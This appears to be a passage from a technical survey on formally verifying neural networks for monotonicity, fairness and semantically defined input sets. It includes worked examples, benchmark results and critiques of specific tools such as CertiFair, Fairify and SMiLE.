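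The same construction works for other relational properties. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) uses a template that limits the difference x′ᵢ − xᵢ for each input and the difference f(x′) − f(x) between the outputs. For monotonicity, the chosen input may rise, the others stay equal, and the output must not fall. For global robustness, every input may move by up to δ, and the outputs must stay within ε of each other. Under some definitions of fairness, only a protected attribute such as race may change.

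Some properties need more than two runs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) introduced a language for properties that compare k runs of a model. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" needs one run, while "a person who was denied a loan should still be denied it if their income falls" needs two. The largest example in the paper needs 20. A program tries to land a simulated spacecraft in ten games on the original terrain and ten on lower ground, where it has more time to land, and it should win at least as many games on the lower ground. The paper's tool tests such properties on generated inputs, so it can find violations but cannot prove that none exist.

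The two-copy construction is exact, but it makes the search harder. Doubling the number of ReLU neurons from n to 2n raises the maximum number of activation patterns from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. In general, the check is co-NP-complete. Simple bounds also become nearly useless. In the example, each copy's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives only the bounds −1 and 1 for the difference.

Bounding the change itself works much better. If x₂ rises by d, the inputs to both neurons, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₂ − x₁, also rise by d. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so f cannot fall either. This proves monotonicity in x₂ without any case splits. When x₁ rises, one neuron's input rises and the other's falls, so this argument does not settle whether f is monotone in x₁.

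Monotonicity also leaves a verifier no margin. The two inputs may be equal, which makes their outputs equal, so the minimum of f(x′) − f(x) is at most zero. A tool that bounds the copies separately therefore cannot prove monotonicity by splitting the input set into smaller boxes, just as splitting could not prove f ≤ 1 in the first section. The user can allow a tiny drop in the output, or compare only inputs at least a certain distance apart, but both weaken the guarantee.

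For ReLU networks there is also a check that needs only one copy. Within each activation pattern the network is linear, so it has a fixed slope in each input. Over a box of inputs, it is monotone in an input exactly when that slope is zero or positive in every pattern that covers more than a boundary. For f, the four patterns give:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | f becomes | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
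| on | on | 2x₂ − 1 | 0 | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | x₂ − x₁ | −1 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Monotonicity fails only where the slope is −1, and both points of the counterexample lie in that part of the square. With the mixed-integer encoding from the first section, where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the slope in x₁ is a₁ − a₂, and a solver can search for its minimum. In deeper networks the slope contains products of these variables, which makes the program larger. Mixed-integer programming has been used to guarantee monotonicity since at least 2020, when Liu and colleagues proposed a verifier based on it, according to Francobaldi and colleagues.

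### Checks around a single point

All of this concerns global monotonicity, which compares every pair of inputs in the domain. A local check fixes one of the two inputs at a known data point x*. Its output f(x*) is then a fixed number, so the check needs only one copy of the model. The query becomes an operating rule that f(x) must be at least f(x*) for every x obtained from x* by raising the chosen input variable by up to a given amount.

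Local monotonicity is much easier to verify, but it proves much less. In the example, f passes the local check in x₁ at (0.5, 0.5), because the output there is 0 and can only go up. It fails at (0, 0.5), so a bank that checked only the applicant at (0.5, 0.5) would miss the failure.

A local certificate does not even show that the network is monotone within the region it covers. Along the line x₂ = 0.5, f equals |x₁ − 0.5|, which falls from 0.5 to 0 and then rises back to 0.5 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1. The output at x* = (1, 0.5) is 0.5, so a check that lowering x₁ from x* never raises the output above 0.5 succeeds over the whole range from 0 to 1. The check misses the decrease over the first half of that range because it compares each point only with x*.

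### Hyperproperties and VNN-LIB 2.0

In formal methods, a hyperproperty is a requirement on several runs of a system taken together. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, bring this idea to neural networks. Their formalism covers monotonicity, global robustness, a form of fairness and Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the output can change:

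|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

This holds for f with L = 2 if the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any coordinate. Boetius and Leue check such properties using existing verifiers that can handle general computational graphs. The graph can contain several copies of the network and the arithmetic that compares them.

Under version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, users had to build that combined network by hand. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out two drawbacks. The verifier cannot detect that the two halves of the merged file are the same network, so it cannot reuse bounds from one half in the other. The merged file also differs from the one the developers deploy.

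Version 2.0, whose release Matthew Daggitt announced on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025, removes the need for merging. Apart from a version line and the limits that keep all inputs between 0 and 1, a query about the monotonicity of f in x₁ looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
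  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The assertions describe a counterexample. If the verifier finds values that satisfy all of them, such as X = (0, 0.5) and U = (0.2, 0.5), f is not monotone in x₁. If it proves that no such values exist, f is monotone in x₁. The last comparison must be strict, because otherwise any two equal inputs would count as a counterexample.

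The line "equal-to f" marks the two networks as identical, so the verifier can transfer bounds between them. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much more efficient. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", marks two networks as having the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Users can also constrain values inside a network and multiply variables.

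Some monotonicity specifications need to multiply inputs. Suppose a bank's network scores applicants using their income and debt-to-income ratio. If the specification compares two applicants with the same ratio but different incomes, the one with the higher income also has more debt, so a lower score may be reasonable. To compare two applicants with the same debt, the specification has to require that income times ratio be equal for both. A verifier will check either version, so the user has to notice the difference.

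A verifier proves a requirement by showing that no inputs satisfy every assertion in a query. A single VNN-LIB query can therefore express requirements of the form "for all x and x′", but not "for every x there is some x′". A bank would need the second form if it wanted to promise that every rejected applicant could get the loan by changing something within their control.

### What verifiers have settled

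The largest networks in a benchmark with monotonicity queries belong to NN4Sys, a collection of networks for computer systems. Of its eleven networks, four estimate row counts for databases, five choose the quality of streamed video and two predict where a database has stored a record. They have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters, and between 1 and 308 inputs vary in each query. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries, none of which had a counterexample. Vibecheck proved 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121.

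Those totals combine monotonicity with limits on the prediction error, and only the row-count and video networks have monotonicity queries. The results therefore do not show that anyone has proved monotonicity for a network with 37 million parameters. The benchmark's developers also adapted the networks to suit verifiers, so the proofs may not hold for the systems the networks were based on.

The Collins benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components uses local monotonicity. Its queries shift sensor readings by 5 to 20 percent from a given data point. The three networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs. Of the 62 queries, 45 hold and 17 fail, but these totals also include queries about local robustness and operating rules.

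A newer benchmark, monotonic_acasxu_2026, exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0 and contains 50 queries on 31 networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found counterexamples to all 50, and CORA to 47. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of the benchmark from its proposers, so it is unclear which inputs and scores the queries compare, and whether the failures matter for flight safety. There is no obvious reason why a collision-avoidance score should always rise or fall with, say, the other aircraft's heading. Since every query has a counterexample, the benchmark tests how well tools find pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity, but not whether they can prove monotonicity.

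Another new benchmark, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, gives better evidence that tools can prove relational properties. Judging by its name, it compares collision-avoidance networks that have the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries, with 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples. PyRAT proved 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. If the benchmark uses networks of the usual ACAS Xu size, current tools can therefore prove properties that relate two networks of a few hundred neurons each. The competition results offer little clear evidence that tools can prove global monotonicity for much larger networks.

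### Networks that are monotone by design

A developer who checks a network after training may get a timeout, or a counterexample that does not show how to repair the network. The developer can instead choose a design that cannot violate monotonicity. The simplest such design requires all weights on paths from the chosen input to the output to be nonnegative. Raising the input then never lowers the value of any neuron along the way, so the output cannot fall. The network f meets this condition for x₂ but not for x₁, whose weight in the second neuron is −1.

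This guarantee needs no verifier and holds for inputs of any size, but the sign rule also excludes networks that are monotone for other reasons. For example, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x), so a verifier would certify it as monotone, but the sign rule excludes it because it contains a negative weight.

A ReLU network whose weights are all zero or positive can compute only convex functions, which never get less steep as the input rises. It therefore cannot represent a credit score that rises with income and then levels off, like min(x, 1). One remedy is to give some neurons the function min(0, z), which also never falls but gets less steep as z rises. The network can then compute min(x, 1) as 1 + min(0, x − 1). Francobaldi and colleagues cite several designs that guarantee monotonicity by constraining the weights or the neuron functions.

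Their own method, SMiLE, tries to keep a large, unrestricted network and make verification easy. It computes

f(x) = g(clip(h(x), l(x), u(x))),

where h is the large network, l and u are much smaller ones, and g is linear. The clip function replaces h(x) with l(x) if it is too low and with u(x) if it is too high. A verifier can then ignore h and prove the property for every value between l(x) and u(x), which includes whatever h produces. This is sound, but it may reject a network whose actual outputs are fine.

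During training, a mixed-integer solver repeatedly searches for a pair of inputs that could violate monotonicity, and the training process penalises any violation the solver finds. A final phase adjusts the weights until the solver proves that no such pair remains. If the solver runs out of time, it can still return an upper bound on the worst violation.

The drawbacks are clearest in an experiment on global robustness, where the task was to recognise the digit zero. All 15 SMiLE networks were proved robust. Their accuracy on clean images was 98.8 percent for the smallest permitted change to the pixels and 95.9 percent for the largest, compared with 99.6 percent for an ordinary network. Training took about 7,700 seconds on average. A rival method, CROWN-IBP, took about 14,100 seconds and was more accurate, but it has to certify each new image separately, which took 11.2 seconds for 1,000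 images, compared with 0.03 seconds for SMiLE.

Francobaldi and colleagues trained SMiLE for monotonicity on nine functions of the form x + α·sin(ωx), eight of which decrease for some values of x. All nine networks reached zero violations, but this is an easy test because there is only one input. A deeper problem is that the solver ignores the large network, h, so it may pick any two values between the bounds, even for two identical inputs. Monotonicity then requires every value between l(x) and u(x) to give the same output. As a result, h no longer influences the output, and the proof in effect covers a network built only from g and the small bounding networks. Excluding identical inputs would not help, because distinct inputs can be arbitrarily close together. Robustness avoids the problem because it lets the outputs differ by ε.

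## Fairness

Two loan applicants who differ only in race should get the same decision. Like monotonicity, this rule compares two runs of a network, and a complete verifier can check it. But "fairness" can mean several different requirements, and a network can provably meet one while badly violating another.

### Four definitions

Let c(x) be the decision about a person x, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Usually the network computes a score and approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Write x = (a, z), where a is the protected attribute, such as race or sex, and z is everything else the network receives.

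**Individual fairness** requires similar people to get similar outputs, an idea that Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012. Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *CertiFair*, count two people as similar if they differ in each attribute i by at most a chosen amount δᵢ. The network is fair over an input set X if, for every x and x′ in X,

if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every i, then c(x) = c(x′).

*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which people within ε of each other must get scores within δ of each other.

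**Attribute-only fairness** requires that changing the protected attribute alone never changes the decision:

c(a, z) = c(a′, z) for all a, a′ and z.

Verification papers often call this "counterfactual" or "dependency" fairness. It is the special case of individual fairness in which δᵢ covers the whole range of the protected attribute and is zero for the others. Both definitions are claims about every pair of inputs, so the two-copy construction used for monotonicity turns them into ordinary queries.

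**Causal counterfactual fairness** takes into account that a person who had belonged to another group might also have had a different income or gone to a different school. Let u be everything about the person that group membership does not influence, and let z(a, u) be the other attributes that this person would have had with protected attribute a. In a strict form, the requirement is

c(a, z(a, u)) = c(a′, z(a′, u)) for all a, a′ and u.

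Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires only that each decision be as probable as it would have been had the person's protected attribute been different, given what is known about the person. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) credits them for the definition but formalises the attribute-only version, which changes only the protected input. A verifier's certificate of "counterfactual fairness" therefore usually involves no causal model.

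**Group fairness** compares rates. Its simplest form, demographic parity, is

P(c(x) = 1 | a = 0) = P(c(x) = 1 | a = 1).

Another rule, equality of opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who merit approval, such as those who would repay a loan. A single pair of people cannot show that a network violates either rule, because a rate depends on how common each kind of person is. Computing a rate exactly means adding up the probability of every input the network approves, by counting or integration. Khedr and Shoukry describe two older tools for checking such rules. FairSquare integrates numerically and does not scale well to neural networks. VeriFair draws samples and can handle large networks, but its guarantee is only statistical.

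The small network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows how much these definitions can differ. Suppose x₁ is a protected attribute that is either 0 or 1, and a bank approves everyone with f ≥ 0.5. For x₂ between 0 and 1, f(0, x₂) and f(1, x₂) both equal x₂, so the decision never depends on x₁ and attribute-only fairness holds.

Suppose x₂ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group 0 but only from 0 to 0.6 in group 1. The bank approves 50 percent of the first group and 17 percent of the second, so demographic parity fails. If belonging to group 1 lowers a person's x₂ by 0.2, causal fairness fails too, because an applicant in group 1 with x₂ = 0.4 would have had x₂ = 0.6 in group 0, and the bank would have approved them.

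Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose x₂ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and a bank approves people in group 0 when x₂ ≥ 0.5 and people in group 1 when x₂ < 0.5. The bank approves 50 percent of each group, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) verifies individual fairness partly because group rates can miss discrimination that cancels out.

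### How the attribute is coded

If x₁ can take values between 0 and 1, f is no longer fair. At x₂ = 0.6 the score is 0.6 for x₁ = 0 and for x₁ = 1, but only 0.2 for x₁ = 0.5, so the bank rejects the applicant with x₁ = 0.5.

The correct verdict depends on what x₁ represents. If x₁ is a yes-or-no attribute, no applicant has the value 0.5, so the counterexample is meaningless. If x₁ is age, rescaled so that the youngest applicant is 0 and the oldest is 1, the bank discriminates against middle-aged applicants, and checking only the two extremes would miss this.

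The result also depends on which change the specification permits. Wurm's definition pairs each person with one mirror image, and a natural choice is to replace x₁ with 1 − x₁. This only swaps the two ReLU terms in f, so f passes the check at every age. It fails if the specification instead compares each person with people of any other age.

Attributes with several categories raise a similar problem. Networks usually receive them as a list of zeros with a single 1. If a verifier lets each entry range freely from 0 to 1, it will also check inputs that describe people who are half in one category and half in another. Khedr and Shoukry avoid this by running a separate query for each combination of categories, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of such attributes.

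### What fairness verifiers have settled

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 ReLU networks with 10 to 318 neurons, most of them from the data science site Kaggle. The networks predict whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year (the Adult data), whether German borrowers are good credit risks, or whether customers of a Portuguese bank will open a term deposit. Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, settled only one of the 25 attribute-only queries within 30 hours.

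Fairify makes the queries smaller by cutting the input set into boxes, because within a box many neurons are off for every input. It proves which neurons are off with interval arithmetic or a small solver query for each neuron, deletes them and gives the rest of the network to Z3. With 30 minutes per network, it settled 19 of the 25, and with an hour and smaller boxes it settled three more. All 22 verdicts were counterexamples, so Fairify proved none of the networks fair.

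A single unfair pair shows that a network is unfair, but a proof of fairness has to cover every box. For most of the census networks, Fairify settled less than 1 percent of the 16,000 boxes in half an hour. It settled all 201 boxes for two small credit networks, with 23 and 24 neurons. Both received the same overall verdict of unfair, even though the first had unfair pairs in 195 boxes and the second in only two.

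Fairify is complete as long as it deletes only neurons it has proved are off. When a query times out, it can also delete neurons that stayed off in 1,000 simulated runs and seem unlikely to matter. This may change the network's decisions, so the verdict holds only for the pruned version, which Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying in place of the original.

Libra, an earlier tool from *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), bounds the neurons in a forward pass and then works backwards to find biased regions of the input set. It works within user-set budgets and, according to Biswas and Rajan, returns no counterexamples, so it is not a complete verifier in the sense used here. Fairify's five networks from work on Libra have 10 to 45 neurons.

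Khedr and Shoukry's tool CertiFair is complete for ReLU networks. It passes the two-copy network to an existing complete verifier, PeregriNN, and reports the share of category combinations that contain no unfair pair. Most of the networks in their experiments have two hidden layers of 20 neurons. After ordinary training on the Adult data, only 1.77 percent of the combinations passed the attribute-only check.

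Khedr and Shoukry also compared global fairness checks with local checks around the people in the training data. One network passed every local check, yet only 66 percent of its category combinations were free of unfair pairs. Another passed 81 percent of the local checks and 6 percent of the global ones.

Current work often checks fairness only locally. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested two networks on the Adult data, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. When only the protected attribute could change, they certified fairness for 89 and 87 percent of the people tested, in less than a second each. When the other attributes could also change by 0.05, the shares fell to 69 and 71 percent, and at 0.10 they fell to 22 and 27 percent. At 0.10, verifying the larger network took an average of 99 seconds per person.

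Tumlin and colleagues describe these certificates as exact, but each covers only one person and people similar to them. A local check that changes only the attribute doesn't need a verifier if the attribute has few possible values, since anyone can run the network once for each value. NNV3 does not yet support group fairness.

### Similar people on opposite sides of a threshold

Over a continuous set of inputs, a network satisfies individual fairness only if it gives everyone the same decision. If it approved one person and rejected another, a series of steps smaller than δᵢ would lead from the first person's attributes to the second's, and at some step the decision would have to flip between two people who count as similar.

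*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) points out that CertiFair avoids this collapse only because it treats each combination of categories separately. Within a combination that passes, the decision still cannot depend on any numerical attribute that the specification allows to vary. For example, if age and working hours may both vary slightly, the decision cannot depend on either.

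To fix this, Athavale and colleagues require equal decisions only if the network's confidence in at least one of them exceeds a threshold κ. Decisions near the boundary may then differ if the network is unsure about both. They tested this on networks of up to 50 neurons with the complete verifier Marabou, and proved the German credit network fair with respect to sex and age at κ = 0.5, in 10 and 11 seconds respectively. But that network is 71 percent accurate, and 70 percent of the people in the data are good risks, so it may pass because it approves nearly everyone.

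On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the method found counterexamples for ethnicity at κ = 0.5 and 0.99. A proof at κ = 0.999 took 171 minutes. However, the method computes confidence by replacing a curved function with straight pieces that may be off by 0.005, which is more than the distance from 0.999 to 1. The proof may therefore guarantee very little about the original network. The approximation also means the method is sound but not complete.

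### Fair training and repair

Since ordinary training so rarely produces a fair network, several groups have built fairness into the training itself. CertiFair uses bound propagation on the two-copy network to compute an upper limit on how much two people's scores can differ, then adds a multiple of this limit to the training loss. As written, the limit covers all pairs and not only similar ones, so pushing it to zero would give everyone the same score. In practice, training stops short of that and the verifier checks the result. For attribute-only fairness, Khedr and Shoukry report:

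| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training | Combinations certified, ordinary | Combinations certified, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| German credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |

The loss of accuracy can quickly grow beyond two to three percentage points. When the law school specification also allowed small differences in numerical attributes, accuracy fell to 79.9 percent and the share of positive decisions dropped from 21.5 to 9.1 percent. Khedr and Shoukry track that share because a network can become fair by giving everyone the same decision. In another experiment on the German data, every combination was certified under the strongest fairness penalty, but accuracy fell to 66.3 percent, about what calling everyone a good risk would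 achieve.

Some of the accuracy lost through fair training may only be lost agreement with biased decisions, because the labels may themselves record past discrimination. This is plausible for data on past approvals, but less so where the label records an outcome such as repayment. Accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish lost agreement with biased labels from a real loss of predictive accuracy.

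Benussi and colleagues had earlier used mixed-integer programming for both certification and training. Users can stop their "anytime" method early and still have a valid bound. According to Khedr and Shoukry, it needed nine hours to train a network with one layer of 100 neurons, whereas CertiFair trained much larger networks in under 20 minutes. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) also pursues certified individual fairness through training.

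Repair starts from a trained network. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, pick 100 people from the training data and, for each person, consider the set of everyone who differs from them only in the protected attribute. For each set, their method, ProF, bounds the values that reach the last layer and adjusts the earlier layers to narrow those bounds. It then searches for the smallest change to the last layer that puts all the scores in each set on the same side of the threshold.

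The second step is difficult because the unknown changes to the weights multiply the unknown values that reach the layer. Ma and colleagues use linear programming duality to remove these products, which leaves a mixed-integer program that a standard solver can handle. Any solution guarantees fairness for the 100 chosen people, but the bounds are overestimates, so the method may change the network more than necessary.

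The evaluation of ProF covered nine settings, each pairing one of four datasets with one protected attribute. Before repair, an average of 9.2 percent of the chosen people would have received a different decision with another value of that attribute, and after repair none would have. The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

The guarantee does not cover anyone else, although the improvement mostly carried over to them. Across the full datasets, the share of people with such a conflict fell from 10.6 to 0.4 percent. Four tools that search for unfair pairs still found, on average, 5 to 16 percent as many pairs as before.

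If attribute-only fairness is the whole requirement, the bank can make a much simpler repair by feeding the network the same value of the protected attribute for every applicant. The decision then cannot depend on that attribute for any input, and the proof takes one line. Ma and colleagues do not include this option among the methods they compare, so it is unclear how much it would reduce accuracy. The repair would not achieve the broader forms of individual fairness, which also limit the effect of small differences in other attributes.

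### Proxies for the protected attribute

The main weakness of attribute-only fairness is that a network satisfies the definition automatically if sex is not one of its inputs, however much it infers from the others. The Adult data, for example, includes a "relationship" attribute with values such as "husband" and "wife". A network that does not use the sex attribute could treat wives worse than husbands and still receive a valid certificate of fairness with respect to sex.

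One reply is that using a protected attribute directly is wrong in itself, and that a global certificate rules it out for every possible applicant, which no audit of past decisions can do. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow claim, but it does not justify calling the network "fair" without saying which definition the proof covers.

Another reply is to write a better specification, one that changes a protected attribute and its proxies together. For example, a query can compare a male husband with a female wife and keep everything else equal. This works for obvious proxies, but most are only partial. Income and postcode may correlate with race and also carry information that a lender can legitimately use. Forbidding any effect of every correlated attribute could leave the network with almost nothing to base a decision on.

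A causal model can specify how much of each attribute should change. If the function z(a, u) is piecewise linear, developers can place it in front of each copy of the network, and a complete verifier can check the strict form of causal fairness for every u. The proof then depends on the causal model, just as a proof about a drone depends on the model of its physics. Engineers can test the physics model by flying the drone, but developers cannot test the causal model the same way, because nobody can observe what attributes a person would have had in another group.

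### Impossible people and the choice of similarity

Input sets for fairness queries contain many people who could not exist. The Adult data, for example, records schooling in two columns, as a category and as a level, and each category has its own level. One box that Fairify checked on this data let the two columns vary independently, with ten categories and six levels, so at most six of the 60 combinations are possible. In this box, Fairify found two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week, differ only in race and get different decisions.

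A fairness proof still holds for real applicants when the verified set also includes impossible people, meaning combinations of attributes that no real person could have. However, including them makes counterexamples less informative and can prevent a proof for a network that treats all real people fairly. Even a real person may have an impossible counterpart. For example, changing only the sex of a husband produces a female husband, and nothing in the training data determines how the network should treat her.

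Developers can exclude such cases by adding constraints to the input set. Biswas and Rajan support a version of this, which they call targeted fairness, for groups such as salespeople who work more than 50 hours a week. However, a constraint may also exclude a real but unusual applicant, and the guarantee would then not cover that person.

Individual fairness also requires someone to decide who counts as similar. In one set of experiments, Khedr and Shoukry rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and used the same δ for all of them. With δ = 0.05 and the usual ranges of the Adult data, an age gap of about three and a half years counts as just as negligible as a $5,000 gap in capital gains, though nothing in the network or the data shows that these differences matter equally.

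Some researchers learn the similarity measure from data instead. Khedr and Shoukry avoid this because the guarantee would then depend on a second model that nobody has verified. A hand-written measure at least lets the people it affects see the judgement and dispute it.

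## Input sets defined by meaning

Tilting an image of a 7 by a few degrees, or adding light fog to a photo of a stop sign, doesn't change what the image shows. Engineers would like to certify that a network still classifies the image correctly after changes like these, but these changes alter many pixels by far more than the small boxes used for local robustness allow.

A larger box does not help, because it soon contains images the network misclassifies. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, give an example from the MNIST digits. For one test image of a 1, even the closest training image differs by 0.53 in at least one pixel. Yet changing that training image by at most 0.2 per pixel can make the network classify it as an 8. Any box around the training image that is large enough to include the test image therefore also contains a counterexample.

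The network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), gives a small example of the problem. Suppose its inputs come from a two-pixel camera, and a bright stripe one pixel wide slides from the first pixel to the second. When the stripe has moved a fraction t of the way, the image is (1 − t, t). The claim to verify is that f ≤ 0.5 for all t from 0 to 0.75.

In the smallest box around these images, x₁ runs from 0.25 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.75. The box contains the point (1, 0.75), where f = 0.75, so the claim fails there. But no position of the stripe makes both pixels that bright. On the images that can occur, f equals ReLU(2t − 1), which is at most 0.5, so the claim is true.

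### Joining a map to the network

A semantic input set consists of everything that a map g produces when its parameters p range over a simple set P, usually a box:

X = {g(p) : p in P}.

The parameters might be an angle, a fog density or a camera position. In the example, g(t) = (1 − t, t), and P is the interval from 0 to 0.75.

Feeding the output of g into the network N gives one larger network that computes N(g(p)). The specification becomes "N(g(p)) satisfies Y for every p in P", which is an ordinary query with p as the input. The effective input dimension, the number of quantities that the specification lets vary, drops from thousands of pixels to a few parameters. This makes it practical to split the input set. Cutting every range in half gives 16 pieces for four parameters, but 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. However, the combined network is deeper than N, which makes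 the bounds looser.

If g and N are both ReLU networks, the joined network is one too, so a complete verifier remains complete. If g contains curved functions such as sines or sigmoids, the verifier is no longer guaranteed to be complete, as with the power-grid networks. This usually matters less here, because a verifier can divide a set with only four or five free inputs into very small boxes.

The map also makes operating rules possible for networks that take images, because p can include quantities such as a distance or a heading.

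### Formulas and rendered scenes

For some changes, g is a short formula. The simplest model of fog mixes each pixel x with the fog's colour w, giving (1 − t)·x + t·w. This is linear in t, so the joined network is still a ReLU network. But the formula describes an even haze, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a single photograph does not record distances.

A shear slides each row of an image sideways in proportion to its height. If the new pixel values are interpolated between neighbours, each is a piecewise linear function of the amount of shear, and a ReLU network can compute it exactly. Rotation is harder. After a rotation by θ, the pixel at (u, v) takes its value from the point (u·cos θ + v·sin θ, v·cos θ − u·sin θ) of the original image, usually by interpolating between four neighbours. Because the formula contains sines, cosines and their products, verification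 is no longer guaranteed to be complete.

A formula of this kind cannot show what a camera would see from another position, because the new view may reveal surfaces that the old one hid, so g needs a model of the scene. MetaRoom, a competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses dense three-dimensional point clouds of indoor rooms. A classifier must keep choosing the correct label out of 20 while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another.

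MetaRoom uses the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the camera movement, worked out in advance, instead of joining the renderer to the classifier. The verifier checks the whole box that these limits define over 5,376 colour values. In 2026 three tools, including α,β-CROWN, proved 93 of the 100 queries and found counterexamples for 6. As with the sliding stripe, the box contains images that no camera position produces, so those six counterexamples may not be real failures. The 93 proofs cover every camera position in the range if the pixel limits are right.

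Typical queries, though, allow a movement of only 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of travel along a single line would take about 50,000 such certificates.

### Generative networks

When there is neither a formula nor a model of the scene, a generative network can learn g from examples, as in three benchmarks in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

The first, dist_shift, tests an MNIST classifier on sheared digits. Its generative network takes an original digit and a few numbers describing a shear, and outputs the sheared digit. For each original, another network computes typical values of these numbers, and the query covers a ball around them. The joined network has 792 inputs, but the query fixes the 784 pixels of the original, so only eight numbers vary. A formula could have produced the shears exactly, but a learned map also works for changes that nobody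 has a formula for.

In the cGAN (conditional generative adversarial network) benchmark, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. Its inputs are that distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The generator is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In this benchmark, the discriminator also estimates the distance to the vehicle. The specification requires the estimate to stay in a range slightly wider than the range of requested distances.

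LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator draws the view from the aircraft's sideways offset and heading error, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that stand for changes in the environment. Each query checks that the steering command stays close to a linear function of these inputs x:

A·x + b + l ≤ N(g(x)) ≤ A·x + b + u,

where l and u set the permitted error. With such bounds, engineers can analyse the closed loop using simple linear models in place of the image network.

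The best results in 2026 were:

| Benchmark | Free inputs | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist_shift | 8 | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| cGAN | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| MetaRoom, for comparison | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |

Several tools settled every query in dist_shift and LinearizeNN, even though the dist_shift network contains sigmoids. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters, and only one cGAN query remained unresolved.

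The meaning of these verdicts depends on the generator. A cGAN proof establishes that the discriminator's distance estimate matches the image the generator produced. If the generator placed every vehicle too close and the discriminator made the opposite error, the proof would still succeed, and the discriminator would misjudge distances in real photographs. A counterexample is also ambiguous, because either network could be wrong. Someone has to look at the generated image to find out which, and may still not be able to tell 20 metres from 22.

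LinearizeNN has two numbers to represent every difference in light, weather and runway markings, so a certificate covers only the differences that those numbers can represent.

### Networks that recognise a concept

A second network can also define the input set by recognising images instead of producing them. In 2022 Xie, Kersting and Neider, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed specifications such as

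if g(x) = "stop sign", then N(x) = "decelerate",

where N drives a car and g is a separate network trained to detect stop signs. Nobody has to describe a stop sign in terms of pixels. The verifier runs both networks on the same image x, much as it runs two copies of one network to check monotonicity. If both are ReLU networks, a complete verifier can settle the query. But every pixel is free, so the query does not become any easier, as it does with a generator.

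Xie and colleagues tried the idea on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, using networks with hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons. One of their properties required N to output a class whenever g detected that class. Their tool found a counterexample in every digit query except one, which timed out, and proved the property in every traffic sign query.

The traffic-sign proofs are probably vacuous. Xie and colleagues believe that g never detected its class in such coarse images, in which case the "if" part is never true and the property holds whatever N does. A separate query can reveal this by using the verifier to search for any image that g accepts.

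Even when g works, the two networks only have to agree. The proof does not cover real stop signs that g misses, and the verifier also searches meaningless images that g misclassifies as stop signs. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from N, preferably with a different design, to make shared errors less likely. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks for important concepts.

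Another of their specifications uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, to keep the search close to realistic images. An autoencoder tends to work well only on inputs that resemble its training data, so the specification limits the property to images that the autoencoder reproduces to within ε. Adding this condition made the counterexamples for digits, which had often been random noise, much more meaningful.

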